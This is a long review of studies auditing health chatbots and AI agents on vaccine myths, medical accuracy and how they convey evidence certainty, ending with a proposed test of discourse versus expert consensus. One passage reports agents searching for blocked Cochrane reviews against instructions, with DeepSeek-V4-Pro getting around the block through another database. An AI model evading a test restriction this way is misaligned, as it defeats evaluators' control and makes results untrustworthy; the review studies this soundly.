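In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) found no failures when they tested the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccination myths. The myths came from a list compiled by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. Each model received each myth in two forms. A "curious skeptic" asked whether the myth was true, while a "convinced believer" claimed that clear evidence and an expert consensus supported it and asked the model to compile that evidence.

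Two medical raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged that all 66 answers explicitly addressed and refuted the misinformation. They also rated scientific accuracy from 1 to 5. The median was 4.5 for both forms, and no answer's average rating fell below 3.

The raters agreed on every yes-or-no judgment, but kappa can't be calculated when both raters always say yes. The agreement expected by chance is then also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. The researchers also considered kappa unsuitable for the accuracy ratings because they were so tightly clustered. They used Gwet's AC2 instead, which is less affected by clustering, and got 0.82 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement.

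Zero failures in 66 answers is compatible with a small failure rate. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on that rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers, which is 4.5% here and about 9% for the 33 answers to the convinced believer. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only eleven myths and the researchers asked each question once per model.

All the researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, but the yes-or-no rule leaves limited room for bias, and they have published the ratings. They date the prompts to July 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so either the date or the model name must be wrong.

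### Why the failure rates differ

| | Misinformation-prone fields | Preventive care | Vaccine myths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 in five fields | 142 about recommended services | 11 myths in two forms |
| Wording | Designed to mislead | A person asks for advice | Neutral, or claiming expert support |
| Answers collected | February 2025 | Mid-2025 and mid-2026 | July 2025, according to the researchers |
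| Graders | Two experts per field | GPT-4.1 mini, twice | Two medical raters |
| An answer fails if | It could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | It doesn't match the recommendation | It doesn't explicitly refute the myth |
| Failure rate | 49.6% | 45%, then 32% | 0% |

Even on vaccines, Tiller and colleagues found that 22% of the answers were problematic, whereas Reis and colleagues found none that failed. Different grading rules could explain much of this gap. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines overload a baby's immune system, and a chatbot replies that research has found no such effect but that some families prefer to delay the shots. This answer could pass the vaccine-myth test because it refutes the myth, but a grader looking for possible harm could call it problematic because mentioning delay could lead the parent to leave the baby unprotected for months.

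How severe a flaw must be to count as an error can matter just as much. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* graded 90 answers about sedation for medical procedures. Four had no factual inconsistencies, 84 had minor ones such as an overgeneralized statement, 2 had moderate ones, and none had major ones. The error rate is 96% if every flaw counts, 2% if only moderate and major ones do, and zero if only major ones do.

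Some audits use quality scales that barely measure accuracy. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* reports scores of 4.2 out of 5 for ChatGPT-5 and 4.1 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on advice about intermittent fasting in kidney disease. These scores come from DISCERN, a questionnaire with items such as whether the aims are clear and whether the text describes each treatment's risks, so they do not necessarily contradict the poor results for nutrition in the *BMJ Open* audit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, warn that differences in such scores do not establish greater accuracy or agreement with guidelines.

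Researchers also disagree about whether caution is a fault. Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of 250 questions, both times responsibly in their view. Johnson and Gaissmaier counted evasive answers as deviations, and GPT-4.1 mini rated almost every answer from 2025 as at least somewhat equivocal. The questions may explain part of this difference, because a chatbot is more likely to mention a doctor when someone asks for a personal medical decision. But making a chatbot more cautious could improve its result in one audit and worsen it in the other.

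The convinced believer's prompt was also leading, so leading wording alone can't explain the gap between the two results on vaccines. But that prompt stated the myth openly, which gave the model something to refute. A question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes, without saying so, that some supplement is worth taking.

The vaccine-myth test also used newer models. Hedrih lists the *BMJ Open* audit's version of ChatGPT as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The grading rule, the questions and the models all differed between the two audits, so comparing their rates can't show how much each difference affected the results. Researchers could find out by having both sets of graders score the same saved answers, then putting the same questions to a newer model.

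Few audits keep up with the release of new models. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported on 44 answers about a wrist injury, eleven each from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity. None of the answers gave potentially harmful advice, but eight (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Gemini and four from Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity had no such errors, but with so few answers, their true error rates could plausibly be as high as about a quarter.

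There seem to be no formal audits yet of the general-purpose models released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.5 was already available in April. The closest is an informal audit in which Gounder put 37 health questions to the chatbot on America.gov. That chatbot uses only official sources, so her results may not apply to the same underlying models elsewhere.

### Whether wrong answers come from social media

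CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* quotes Tiller and colleagues, who attribute the errors to word prediction and to the forums and social media in the training text. They also say the scientific material in that text is limited to publicly available studies, which make up 30% to 50% of published research.

This is a plausible explanation of how a chatbot could learn a popular error, but the audit did not test it. The researchers did not count how often any body of online text took each position, so they could not check whether the problematic answers matched what most people write. Some answers may have repeated a popular claim, while others may have been incomplete, outdated or invented.

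The results for Grok are weak evidence that online discourse shapes health answers, although its developer, xAI, partly trained it on posts from X. epocrates reports that Tiller and colleagues mention this training when discussing Grok's higher-than-expected number of highly problematic answers. They call the explanation speculative, and the difference is small. Answer quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots overall (p = 0.566). Grok's excess of highly problematic answers had a z-score of 2.07, which corresponds to about 15 such answers when an even split would give about 10. With five chatbots and three grades, there are 15 such comparisons, and about one in twenty would look this unusual by chance.

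ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Grok therefore gave three more problematic answers than ChatGPT. BMJ Group makes the difference look much larger by reporting that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That figure must include the somewhat problematic answers, since it matches ScienceAlert's percentage for all problematic answers.

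Even a large gap would not show that posts on X caused it, because developers also give their chatbots standing instructions, which can differ between products. In a PolitiFact article about Grok's hate speech, reposted in HIFA's *Deepfake Doctors*, experts said that Grok's instructions and the material it draws on had probably both contributed. Both could also affect its health answers.

The difference between topics is much larger than the difference between chatbots, and it has several possible causes. In ScienceAlert, Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, describes nutrition and athletic performance as fields with a lot of conflicting advice online and little rigorous evidence. If popular advice causes the poor answers, the chatbots should repeat what most websites say, but thin evidence could also lead them to go wrong through overconfidence alone.

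Another possible explanation is uneven post-training, which Garg and Fetzer suggested as the reason for the topic differences they found. Developers may have spent less effort on ice baths and the carnivore diet than on vaccine and cancer myths. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Meta said in April 2026 that more than 1,000 physicians had helped select training data for its updated model, and that OpenAI was working with more than 250. These efforts either came too late to explain answers from February 2025 or are too poorly dated to tell, and the companies have not said how they divided the work among topics.

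The audit's design could also have produced some of the pattern. "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" has a well-established answer, while "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?", one of the questions on athletic performance, asks for a prediction. Each field also had its own pair of graders. If the nutrition experts were stricter than the vaccine experts, nutrition would look worse even if the answers were equally good. High agreement within each pair would not reveal the difference in strictness. Checking for it would require some graders to rate answers from more than one field.

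The Task Force study found a similar difference between topics. In 2026, the models matched 83% of recommendations on cancer and 84% on infectious diseases, but only 49% on metabolic, nutritional and endocrine conditions. Strict nutrition experts and leading questions can't have caused that gap, because GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers on every topic and the questions all followed one pattern.

Limited evidence probably explains part of the mismatch. The models did worst on recommendations graded "insufficient evidence", and this grade covers some familiar subjects in the metabolic and nutritional group, such as screening adults for vitamin D deficiency. A mismatch on such a recommendation may also mean the model followed other experts. For example, the Task Force finds too little evidence to judge routine autism screening in young children, but the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends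 it. In 2026, the models matched only 36% of the recommendations for children.

Johnson and Gaissmaier's data are public, so other researchers could compare answers about nutrition and cancer among recommendations with the same grade. If the gap disappears, differences in the strength of the evidence would be enough to explain it. If it remains, online text and uneven post-training would both still be possible causes, and researchers would need to tally the claims made about each recommendation in the training text to separate them.

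## Whether answers convey weak or missing evidence

To match the scientific consensus on a treatment, an answer has to convey how certain experts are as well as what they conclude. If trials suggest that a supplement may slightly improve sleep and a chatbot says that it improves sleep, the chatbot is right about the direction of the effect but misleads readers by presenting a tentative finding as settled. An endorsement rate misses this error because both statements support the claim.

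### How often the evidence is strong

*Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) uses a random sample of 2,428 reviews that Cochrane published between 2008 and March 2021. The reviews contained 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment, and whose evidence they had rated with GRADE. About one in ten of these interventions had high-certainty evidence on the first main outcome listed.

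| Best evidence for the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High, on the first main outcome | 158 | 10.1% |
| High, on another outcome only | 31 | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 472 | 30.1% |
| Low | 533 | 34.0% |
| Very low | 373 | 23.8% |

Evidence can be high-certainty without showing that a treatment works. Of the 158 interventions in the first row, 106 had a statistically significant benefit, and the reviewers judged 87 effective. The rest had good evidence but no clear benefit. Only 577 of the 1,567 interventions had any figures on harm, so if a chatbot says that one of the others has no known harms, its answer may reflect a gap in the research.

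These shares don't apply to all of medicine. Reviewers tend to choose questions that are still open, and Howick and colleagues left out comparisons between two active treatments. They also counted each intervention once, regardless of how many patients receive it.

Reviewers often recommend treatments without high-certainty evidence. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* covers 852 reviews from 2010 and early 2011. The reviewers judged at least one intervention effective in 48.5% of these reviews and found too little evidence to support or refute an intervention in 58%, with some reviews counted in both groups.

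### What the GRADE levels mean

Reviewers who use GRADE normally start by rating evidence from randomized trials "high". They lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, too few participants, or participants unlike the patients in question. Each rating applies to one outcome, so a treatment can have several ratings.

In a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduced cases by 37% at one year, 64% at two years and 80% at five years. The reviewers rated the one-year and five-year results as high certainty but the two-year result as moderate, even though the reduction at two years was larger than at one year. The two-year result was based on ample data, from two trials with 168,540 participants, but one trial found a 76% reduction and the other 45%. This disagreement probably explains the lower rating.

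The table shows how a finding's certainty should affect its wording, according to the rule Gumus (2026) uses to grade answers in *EvidenceAgentBench*.

| Certainty | Confidence in the estimated effect | Matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to it | "The vaccine reduces cholera cases." |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to it | "The vaccine probably reduces cholera cases." |
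| Low | The true effect may be quite different | "The vaccine may reduce cholera cases." |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be quite different | "It is very uncertain whether the vaccine reduces cholera cases." |

Expert reviewers don't always follow this rule. In the abstract of the cholera review, they wrote that two doses of Shanchol "reduces" cases at all three time points, although the evidence for one of them had only moderate certainty. A grader who applied the rule strictly would mark a chatbot down for repeating that sentence.

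### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (May 2025) introduced MedEvidence, which tests whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews when given the same studies. The researchers started from 6,709 Cochrane publications and kept reviews with no more than 12 studies, all with at least an abstract available. Three annotators turned statements from the reviews' results into questions, such as whether stroke prevention is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They dropped a question if studies with usable numbers made up less than 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

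This left 284 questions from 100 reviews. Each had one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant that the reviewers had analyzed the data but could not draw a conclusion, while "insufficient data" meant that no study had the necessary data.

The researchers gave 24 models the full text of each study where possible, and the abstract otherwise. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Random guessing would have matched them on 20%.

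Some weaker models scored badly partly because they did not follow the required answer format. Eight of them gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions. But formatting was not the main problem, since only 58% of valid answers were correct on average.

The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They often confused it with "no difference". The two answers sound alike but have different implications for a patient. "No difference" means the treatments work about equally well, while "uncertain effect" means nobody knows whether they do.

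All 24 models missed one such question, about schoolchildren and staff exposed to COVID-19. It asked whether infections were more common when they tested daily and kept attending school than when they isolated for ten days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It relied on a result for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections, and did not mention the missing data.

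The models also incorrectly answered a question about whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue. DeepSeek V3 concluded that it does. According to its summary of the only study, fatigue fell significantly with the drug but not with a placebo. The reviewers found no difference between the drug and the placebo. A significant fall in one group and a nonsignificant fall in the other don't establish that the groups differ, because both could have improved by similar amounts.

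At least one error made the evidence sound less conclusive than it was. In a question about drainage after surgery, one trial had mixed results and another found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had combined the trials and found no difference.

Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with agreement among the studies. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers' conclusion on 92% of questions where every study on its own supported that conclusion, but on only 41% where none did. The researchers take this as a sign that models don't discount weak studies.

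However, the comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study supported. If a question had only one study and the model misread it, the question would count as both a case with no agreement and a wrong answer. The link with certainty doesn't have this flaw, since the reviewers assigned the certainty ratings.

Telling the models to assess each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. Most medically fine-tuned models did worse than the general models they were based on.

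MedEvidence tests only part of what an answer should convey about certainty. The annotators labeled both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower", so a model could drop the "may" without losing a point. The models tested are also more than a year old.

### When the published answer is online

The MedEvidence models could not search the web. A chatbot that can search may find the review itself and copy its conclusion, which is easier than working it out from the studies.

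Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote questions based on Cochrane reviews and gave the questions to agents, which are models that search and read over many steps before answering. The collection had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main test used 268 questions from reviews published after the models' training data ended.

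A language model split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. The score combines two measures:

precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one. The answer's precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it covers half of the reviewers' conclusion, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.52. An accurate detail that isn't in the review lowers precision, so a low score doesn't mean the answer is mostly false.

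In a "clean-room" version of the test, the researchers blocked Cochrane pages, pages with the review's title, and search results dated after the review's publication. Scores fell for all eight systems, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best agent, o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411 under the same restrictions. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

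Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the agents looked for the Cochrane reviews even after the researchers told them not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the block by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from another database.

A patient would want a chatbot to find a good review, so the open score is more relevant to questions that reviewers have already answered. The clean-room score is a better guide to questions without a review, such as those about a new supplement. But it may underestimate an agent's ability to combine evidence, because a review can contain combined results and certainty ratings that nobody could fully reconstruct from earlier publications.

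Jung and colleagues also tested three public tools without blocking anything. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56.3% of answers from Google AI Overview, 59.0% from Google AI Mode and 50.8% from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians.

These rates are sensitive to grading errors because a single contradiction counts against the whole answer. If the grader wrongly marked a hypothetical 3% of facts as contradictions, 46% of flawless 20-fact answers would appear to contain one (1 − 0.97²⁰). The grading was difficult. On the labels used for precision, the grading model agreed with individual doctors 70% of the time, about as often as two doctors agreed with each other.

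The researchers also read 20 agents' working logs closely. In 18, they found errors in how the agent combined the evidence, such as overstating findings that the reviewers had called very uncertain.

### Naming the certainty but dropping the hedge

Gumus's EvidenceAgentBench, released in November 2026, grades certainty more directly. It has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models searched two databases of medical research and wrote structured answers, which another language model graded.

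Each answer had 10 to 12 points available, including three for the direction of the effect, two for naming a certainty level within one step of the reviewers' rating, and one for wording that matched the rating. Answers lost points for faults such as citing sources the model had not retrieved. The final score was the net points divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero.

| Model | Score when it could find the review | Wording point lost | Clean-room score | Clean-room runs without an answer |
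|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 0.895 | 19% | 0.432 | 13 of 40 |
| nemotron-3.5-super | 0.888 | 33% | 0.570 | 1 of 40 |
| qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 24% | 0.434 | 9 of 40 |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.839 | 33% | 0.320 | 20 of 40 |

An answer that stated a tentative finding as fact but got everything else right would still score at least 0.9 in the second column, because wording is worth only one point. The models lost that point more often than any other, whereas they got the direction wrong in only 3% to 7% of runs.

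In 92% of the runs that lost the wording point, the answer still named an acceptable certainty level. A typical such answer would describe the evidence as low-certainty but also say that the treatment "makes little or no difference", without a "may". A reader who looks only at the main conclusion would miss the uncertainty.

Models that had read the review still worded the effect too strongly in 114 of 639 answers (18%). The models lost the wording point in 48% of runs on low-certainty questions and 29% on moderate-certainty ones, but in only 5% on very-low-certainty ones. In MedEvidence, by contrast, the models did worst on uncertain effects. This is probably because the models in Gumus's study could read the reviewers' statement that the effect was very uncertain, while those in MedEvidence had to work that out themselves.

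Answers given without the review (clean-room answers) were sometimes too cautious. Of 17 low-scoring ones that an AI assistant examined, ten rated the evidence as less certain than the reviewers had, and two overstated it. But when clean-room answers lost the point for wording, the wording was more often too strong than too weak.

Some of the apparent overstatement may come from strict grading. Across both versions of the test, 202 answers lost a point for wording the effect too strongly, and 92 of these plainly stated that there was little or no difference. Gumus has left physicians to decide whether such statements should lose the point.

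The grading model could also be too lenient. Reviewers had found the effect of one treatment very uncertain, but an answer described the evidence as high-certainty and the treatment as making little or no difference. The answer later described the certainty as low to very low. The grading model gave credit for this later description, and the answer scored 0.750.

Gumus wrote the grading criteria himself, and no physician has yet graded any answers. A second grading model withheld the wording point from 27.7% of answers, close to the first model's 26.3%, but two models can make the same mistakes. All four tested models ran on a laptop, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots.

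The clean-room scores also depend on how long the models could search. When Gumus doubled the message limit and reran the 24 questions on which at least one model had run out of messages, two models' scores rose by about 0.29.

### Reading the evidence grade from a model's activations

A model that overstates weak evidence may lack information about how strong the evidence is, or it may have that information but not express it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) investigated this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, using 22 open models and 45,134 clinical claims, 20,611 of which had an evidence grade from high to very low.

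As a model processes a claim, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the last token of each claim and trained a linear readout on them. The readout multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for each grade. He tested it on 3,093 graded claims not used in training.

The median AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate the grades, was 71.8. The AUROC for "low" is how often, as a percentage, the readout gives a randomly chosen claim rated "low" a higher score for "low" than a randomly chosen claim with another rating. Guessing would give 50, and a perfect readout would give 100. The reported figure averages the AUROCs for the four grades.

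Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade of each claim. The models' median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The readout's median accuracy on the same claims was 47.1%.

The accuracy figures make the readout look better than it is. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were rated "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 48.5% of the time. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it doesn't reward giving the same answer every time. The readout's scores had a median correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, while the grades the models stated had a correlation of about −0.03.

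The study's other tests don't support the conclusion that the models assess the evidence correctly but leave that assessment out of their answers. A simple program that counted words and letter sequences, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the readout's score for any of the 22 models. Adding the activations to the word counts made the result worse.

The signal therefore came largely from the words in the claim. For example, claims from well-run drug trials may use different vocabulary from claims from small massage trials, so a readout could learn to separate them without any information about how reliable the trials were.

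A general measure of evidence strength should also work on new topics. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on some medical topics and tested it on others, the median AUROC fell to 58.0. Scores for individual topics ranged from 38.7 to 100, and the highest occurred where a topic's claims came from a single source. When he trained it on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC was 52.0, close to chance. He also changed six models' activations along the direction the readout had found, but this affected the certainty they expressed no more than a random change did.

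The way the grades were assigned may partly explain why the models failed to state them. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) came from a database of clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automated score for risk of bias and labeled the top group "moderate", the middle group "low" and the bottom group "very low".

These labels compare single trials, whereas GRADE normally rates all the evidence on a question. A physician who saw only a sentence about a trial's result would have little basis for guessing which group the trial was in. In the Task Force study, by contrast, GPT-4.1 could reproduce most of the official grades.

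The study is therefore good evidence that the grades these models stated were uninformative on this test. It doesn't show that the models weigh evidence internally, and it is only weak evidence that they can't state a GRADE rating that experts have published.

### Whether models sound sure because online text does

McNeil (2026) argues in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that chatbots sound sure because they learn which words are likely, not how strong the evidence is. He thinks the likely words match the evidence on settled questions because those findings appear so often in print, but that popular writing on less certain questions reports breakthroughs and leaves out corrections. McNeil founded Metafact because web searches left people to weigh health evidence themselves.

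This is plausible, because if most pages about magnesium left out the "may", pretraining would make a model more likely to write "improves sleep" than "may improve sleep". But McNeil overstates the problem by saying that the language doesn't match the evidence for the other 90% of health knowledge. The one-in-ten figure describes interventions in a sample of Cochrane reviews, and a further 30% of them had moderate-certainty evidence, which can justify a fairly confident answer.

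None of these studies measured how confidently online text describes each treatment, so they can't test his explanation directly. Some of their results suggest other causes too. Gumus's models overstated findings even after reading a review that gave the correct certainty, and the MedEvidence models chose "no difference" even when given the studies. These errors could occur without any popular articles about the treatment. The models could have learned from online text to state claims of all kinds without hedging, but they could also have dropped the hedge while shortening a long document. Expert writing may also contribute, as the cholera abstract suggests.

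Post-training may also be a cause, because raters who prefer confident answers would push models toward confident wording. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* cites earlier research that found this effect but does not test it itself. Rubrics written by physicians could make answers more or less confident, depending on whether they reward a clear recommendation or an accurate account of the uncertainty.

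Most chatbot answers in the Task Force study were equivocal, but the hedging was often about what the user should do. A chatbot can say that a supplement improves sleep and then advise the user to consult a doctor before taking it, without mentioning that the evidence is weak.

Researchers could separate these explanations by choosing treatments with the same GRADE rating and counting how often writers hedge about each one in the training text. If online text is the cause, models' answers should contain the least hedging about the treatments that those writers describe most confidently. Testing the same model before and after post-training would show how much post-training changes the wording.

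## A test that can tell discourse from consensus

Testing the two hypotheses requires a support ratio, an expert position and an endorsement rate for every claim, as well as enough divergent claims.

### The closest existing studies

No published study of health claims appears to meet all these conditions. Jia and colleagues measured both the training text and the answers, but they chose twelve disputed or debunked claims, so the experts' position hardly varied. *Facts Fade Fast* compared eight models' answers with the verdicts of Cochrane reviews and also searched Dolma for each review's title. This measures how often online text mentions a review, not how many pages agree with it. Van de Sande and colleagues relied on the models' own estimates of how frequent each statement was. Xu and colleagues compared answers with both training text and a second standard, but they studied Supreme Court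 cases and used public opinion as the second standard.

In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists and language models rated the same scientific statements. The models gave higher ratings than either group. Laypeople's ratings don't measure online text, but the result suggests that a test should allow for model answers that differ from both the public's view and the experts'.

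The most useful data comes from TREC, a series of research competitions for search systems. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) reports that the 2021 health track had 50 questions, 35 of which the organizers evaluated, and drew its documents from one billion English web pages from April 2019. Assessors judged documents for usefulness, credibility and agreement with the correct answer. Several studies have since given chatbots these questions along with documents supporting either answer. These studies measure the expert position and the models' answers, but not online discourse, because they use selected documents. For example, *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) used 920 documents supporting "yes" and 920 supporting "no".

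The TREC collection is the uncleaned version of C4, the corpus Flan-T5 was pretrained on. A researcher could therefore take the 35 questions, count the stances on each in C4 itself, and ask Flan-T5 for its answers. This first version of the test would take little effort, but it would cover few claims and use an old model.

### Choosing the claims

A random sample would contain few claims on which online text and experts disagree, so it would be hard to separate the influence of the text from that of the experts. The researcher has to choose a set of claims in which the experts' position only weakly predicts the support ratio.

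A researcher could start with a long list of claims compiled without regard to popularity, such as the British and EU registers of nutrition and health claims that Garg and Fetzer used. Garg and Fetzer kept only authorized claims, but the EU register also lists rejected claims, in much the same wording. Many of the rejected claims are obscure, and regulators often rejected them because the evidence was insufficient, not because it showed the claim to be false. The researcher would need to add claims from systematic reviews and the TREC questions.

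Next, the researcher does a quick count of perhaps 30 documents per claim and sorts the claims into four groups, based on whether experts accept or reject the claim and whether online documents mostly support or oppose it. The researcher then draws the same number of claims from each group. The final measurements need a new, larger set of documents because some claims will land in the "mostly supported" group by luck. If a claim's true ratio is 50%, 30 documents will show a ratio of 60% or more about 18% of the time.

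In a test of discourse and consensus, the accepted and rejected claims should also come from the same sources and be worded similarly. Otherwise, a model might respond to the phrasing of official advice. Tayebi Arasteh needed claims whose evidence grade did not reveal whether they were true, so he added 395 medical practices that had seemed well supported until a trial overturned them. But among his claims with the highest grade, all the true ones came from one public health body and all the false ones came from the list of overturned practices, so a program could tell them apart by their style.

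### Measuring discourse, experts and answers

For each claim, the researcher randomly samples documents in the corpus that discuss it and labels their stances. With 400 documents that take a side, the margin of error on the support ratio is about five percentage points. The researcher takes experts' positions either from a standard with a stated date, chosen in advance, or from a panel large enough to show the distribution of views.

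The claims have to be precise enough to grade. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* lists one Bing Copilot answer as supporting a false claim. The answer linked clubbed fingernails to lung and heart disease, which is medically sound. But the claim was that "clubbed or curved" nails indicate a serious illness, which is too broad to call simply true or false.

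The model then answers each question many times, in several wordings. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used one neutral wording and two loaded ones. Without any documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 81.6% of 27 general health questions in the neutral wording, 85.2% when the wording favored the correct answer, and 66.7% when it favored the wrong one. However, the wording in favor of a treatment began "My doctor told me", while the wording against it expressed the user's own doubt. A better pair would differ only in direction, such as "My doctor told me that this works" and "My doctor told me that this doesn't work."

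The analysis should include every answer to each claim. Garg and Fetzer collected three answers per claim and scored only the majority answer. Under that rule, a model that supports a claim 40% of the time would usually count as rejecting it, which would hide the partial influence the test is meant to detect.

### Comparing distributions

A model's answers to a question form a distribution, and so do the stances in a corpus of online discourse and the views of an expert panel. A natural measure is the distance from the model's distribution to each of the other two. The table gives an invented example for one claim.

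| | Support | Unsure | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online discourse | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Experts | 2% | 3% | 95% |
| Model | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ × (|difference in support| + |difference in unsure| + |difference in reject|)

The distance between the model and discourse is ½ × (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.40), or 0.40. The distance between the model and the experts is ½ × (0.03 + 0.12 + 0.15), or 0.15. On this scale, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the model is much closer to the experts than to discourse.

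The distance between discourse and the experts is 0.55, which is the sum of the model's distances from each. The model therefore lies on a path between them, a bit more than a quarter of the way from the experts toward discourse. Discourse didn't necessarily cause this shift. The model rejects the claim 15 points less often than the experts do, but 12 of those points went to "unsure" rather than "support", as would also happen with a model that hedges on every medical question.

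Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made this kind of comparison with opinion polls. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were.

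They rejected total variation distance because it ignores the order of the options. Suppose all the experts reject a claim. A model that always says "unsure" and a model that always says "support" are then both at the maximum distance of 1 from the experts, although the second is more wrong. Santurkar and colleagues instead used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. Their score for a set of questions is:

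alignment = average over questions of (1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1))

N is the number of options, and a perfect match scores 1. In the invented example, which has three options, the model's Wasserstein distance is 0.75 from discourse and 0.18 from the experts. Its alignment scores are therefore about 0.63 with discourse and 0.91 with the experts. The calculation treats "unsure" as halfway between support and rejection. Refusals don't fit on that scale, so Santurkar and colleagues reported them separately.

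They found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, but not the range of views within those groups. A health model could do the same, which would make the distance misleading. If 61% of the documents that take a side link fluoride to cancer and a model always affirms the link, the distance is 0.39, even though the model agrees with the online majority every time. A researcher should therefore also calculate the distance to a distribution that puts all the weight on the most common stance.

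Santurkar and colleagues also caution that results from multiple-choice questions may not apply to open-ended answers. People usually ask chatbots health questions in their own words, so it is safer to base the test on sampled free-text answers, even though someone then has to label them.

### Separating the two influences

A distance describes how similar the answers are to each source, but the text and the experts often agree, and similarity to one then brings similarity to the other. A regression can estimate the two influences together:

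endorsement rate = a + b × support ratio + c × expert position + error

The support ratio runs from 0 to 1. The expert position is 1 if experts accept the claim and 0 if they reject it. Unresolved claims are left for the distance measure.

The coefficient a is the expected endorsement rate for a claim that experts reject and no document supports. A high value suggests that the model agrees with almost anything. b is the rise in the endorsement rate when the support ratio goes from 0 to 1 and the expert position stays the same. c is the difference in endorsement rate between accepted and rejected claims with the same support ratio. The error term covers everything else about a claim.

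Under the consensus hypothesis, b is near 0 and c is near 1. Under the discourse hypothesis, c is near 0 and b is clearly positive, with b equal to 1 if the model's answers exactly reproduce the proportions in the text.

Suppose the estimates are a = 0.03, b = 0.20 and c = 0.70. The predicted endorsement rate is then 15% for a rejected claim with a ratio of 60%, and 79% for an accepted claim with a ratio of 30%. The experts' position matters more for this model, but popularity still has an effect. Few claims have a ratio near 0 or 1, so comparing c with the effect of a realistic difference in popularity is fairer than comparing it with b. Raising the ratio from 25% to 75% adds 10 percentage points, compared with 70 for the experts' position.

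### Why a set of debunked claims is not enough

If experts reject every claim in the set, the expert position is always 0, so the term with c drops out and c cannot be estimated, however many such claims are added. The researcher can still estimate b by checking whether the model endorses popular falsehoods more often than unpopular ones.

This can hide differences in c. For example, hypothetical models A and B could both have a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, while c is 0.75 for A and 0 for B.

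| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by experts, 20% support online | 9% | 9% |
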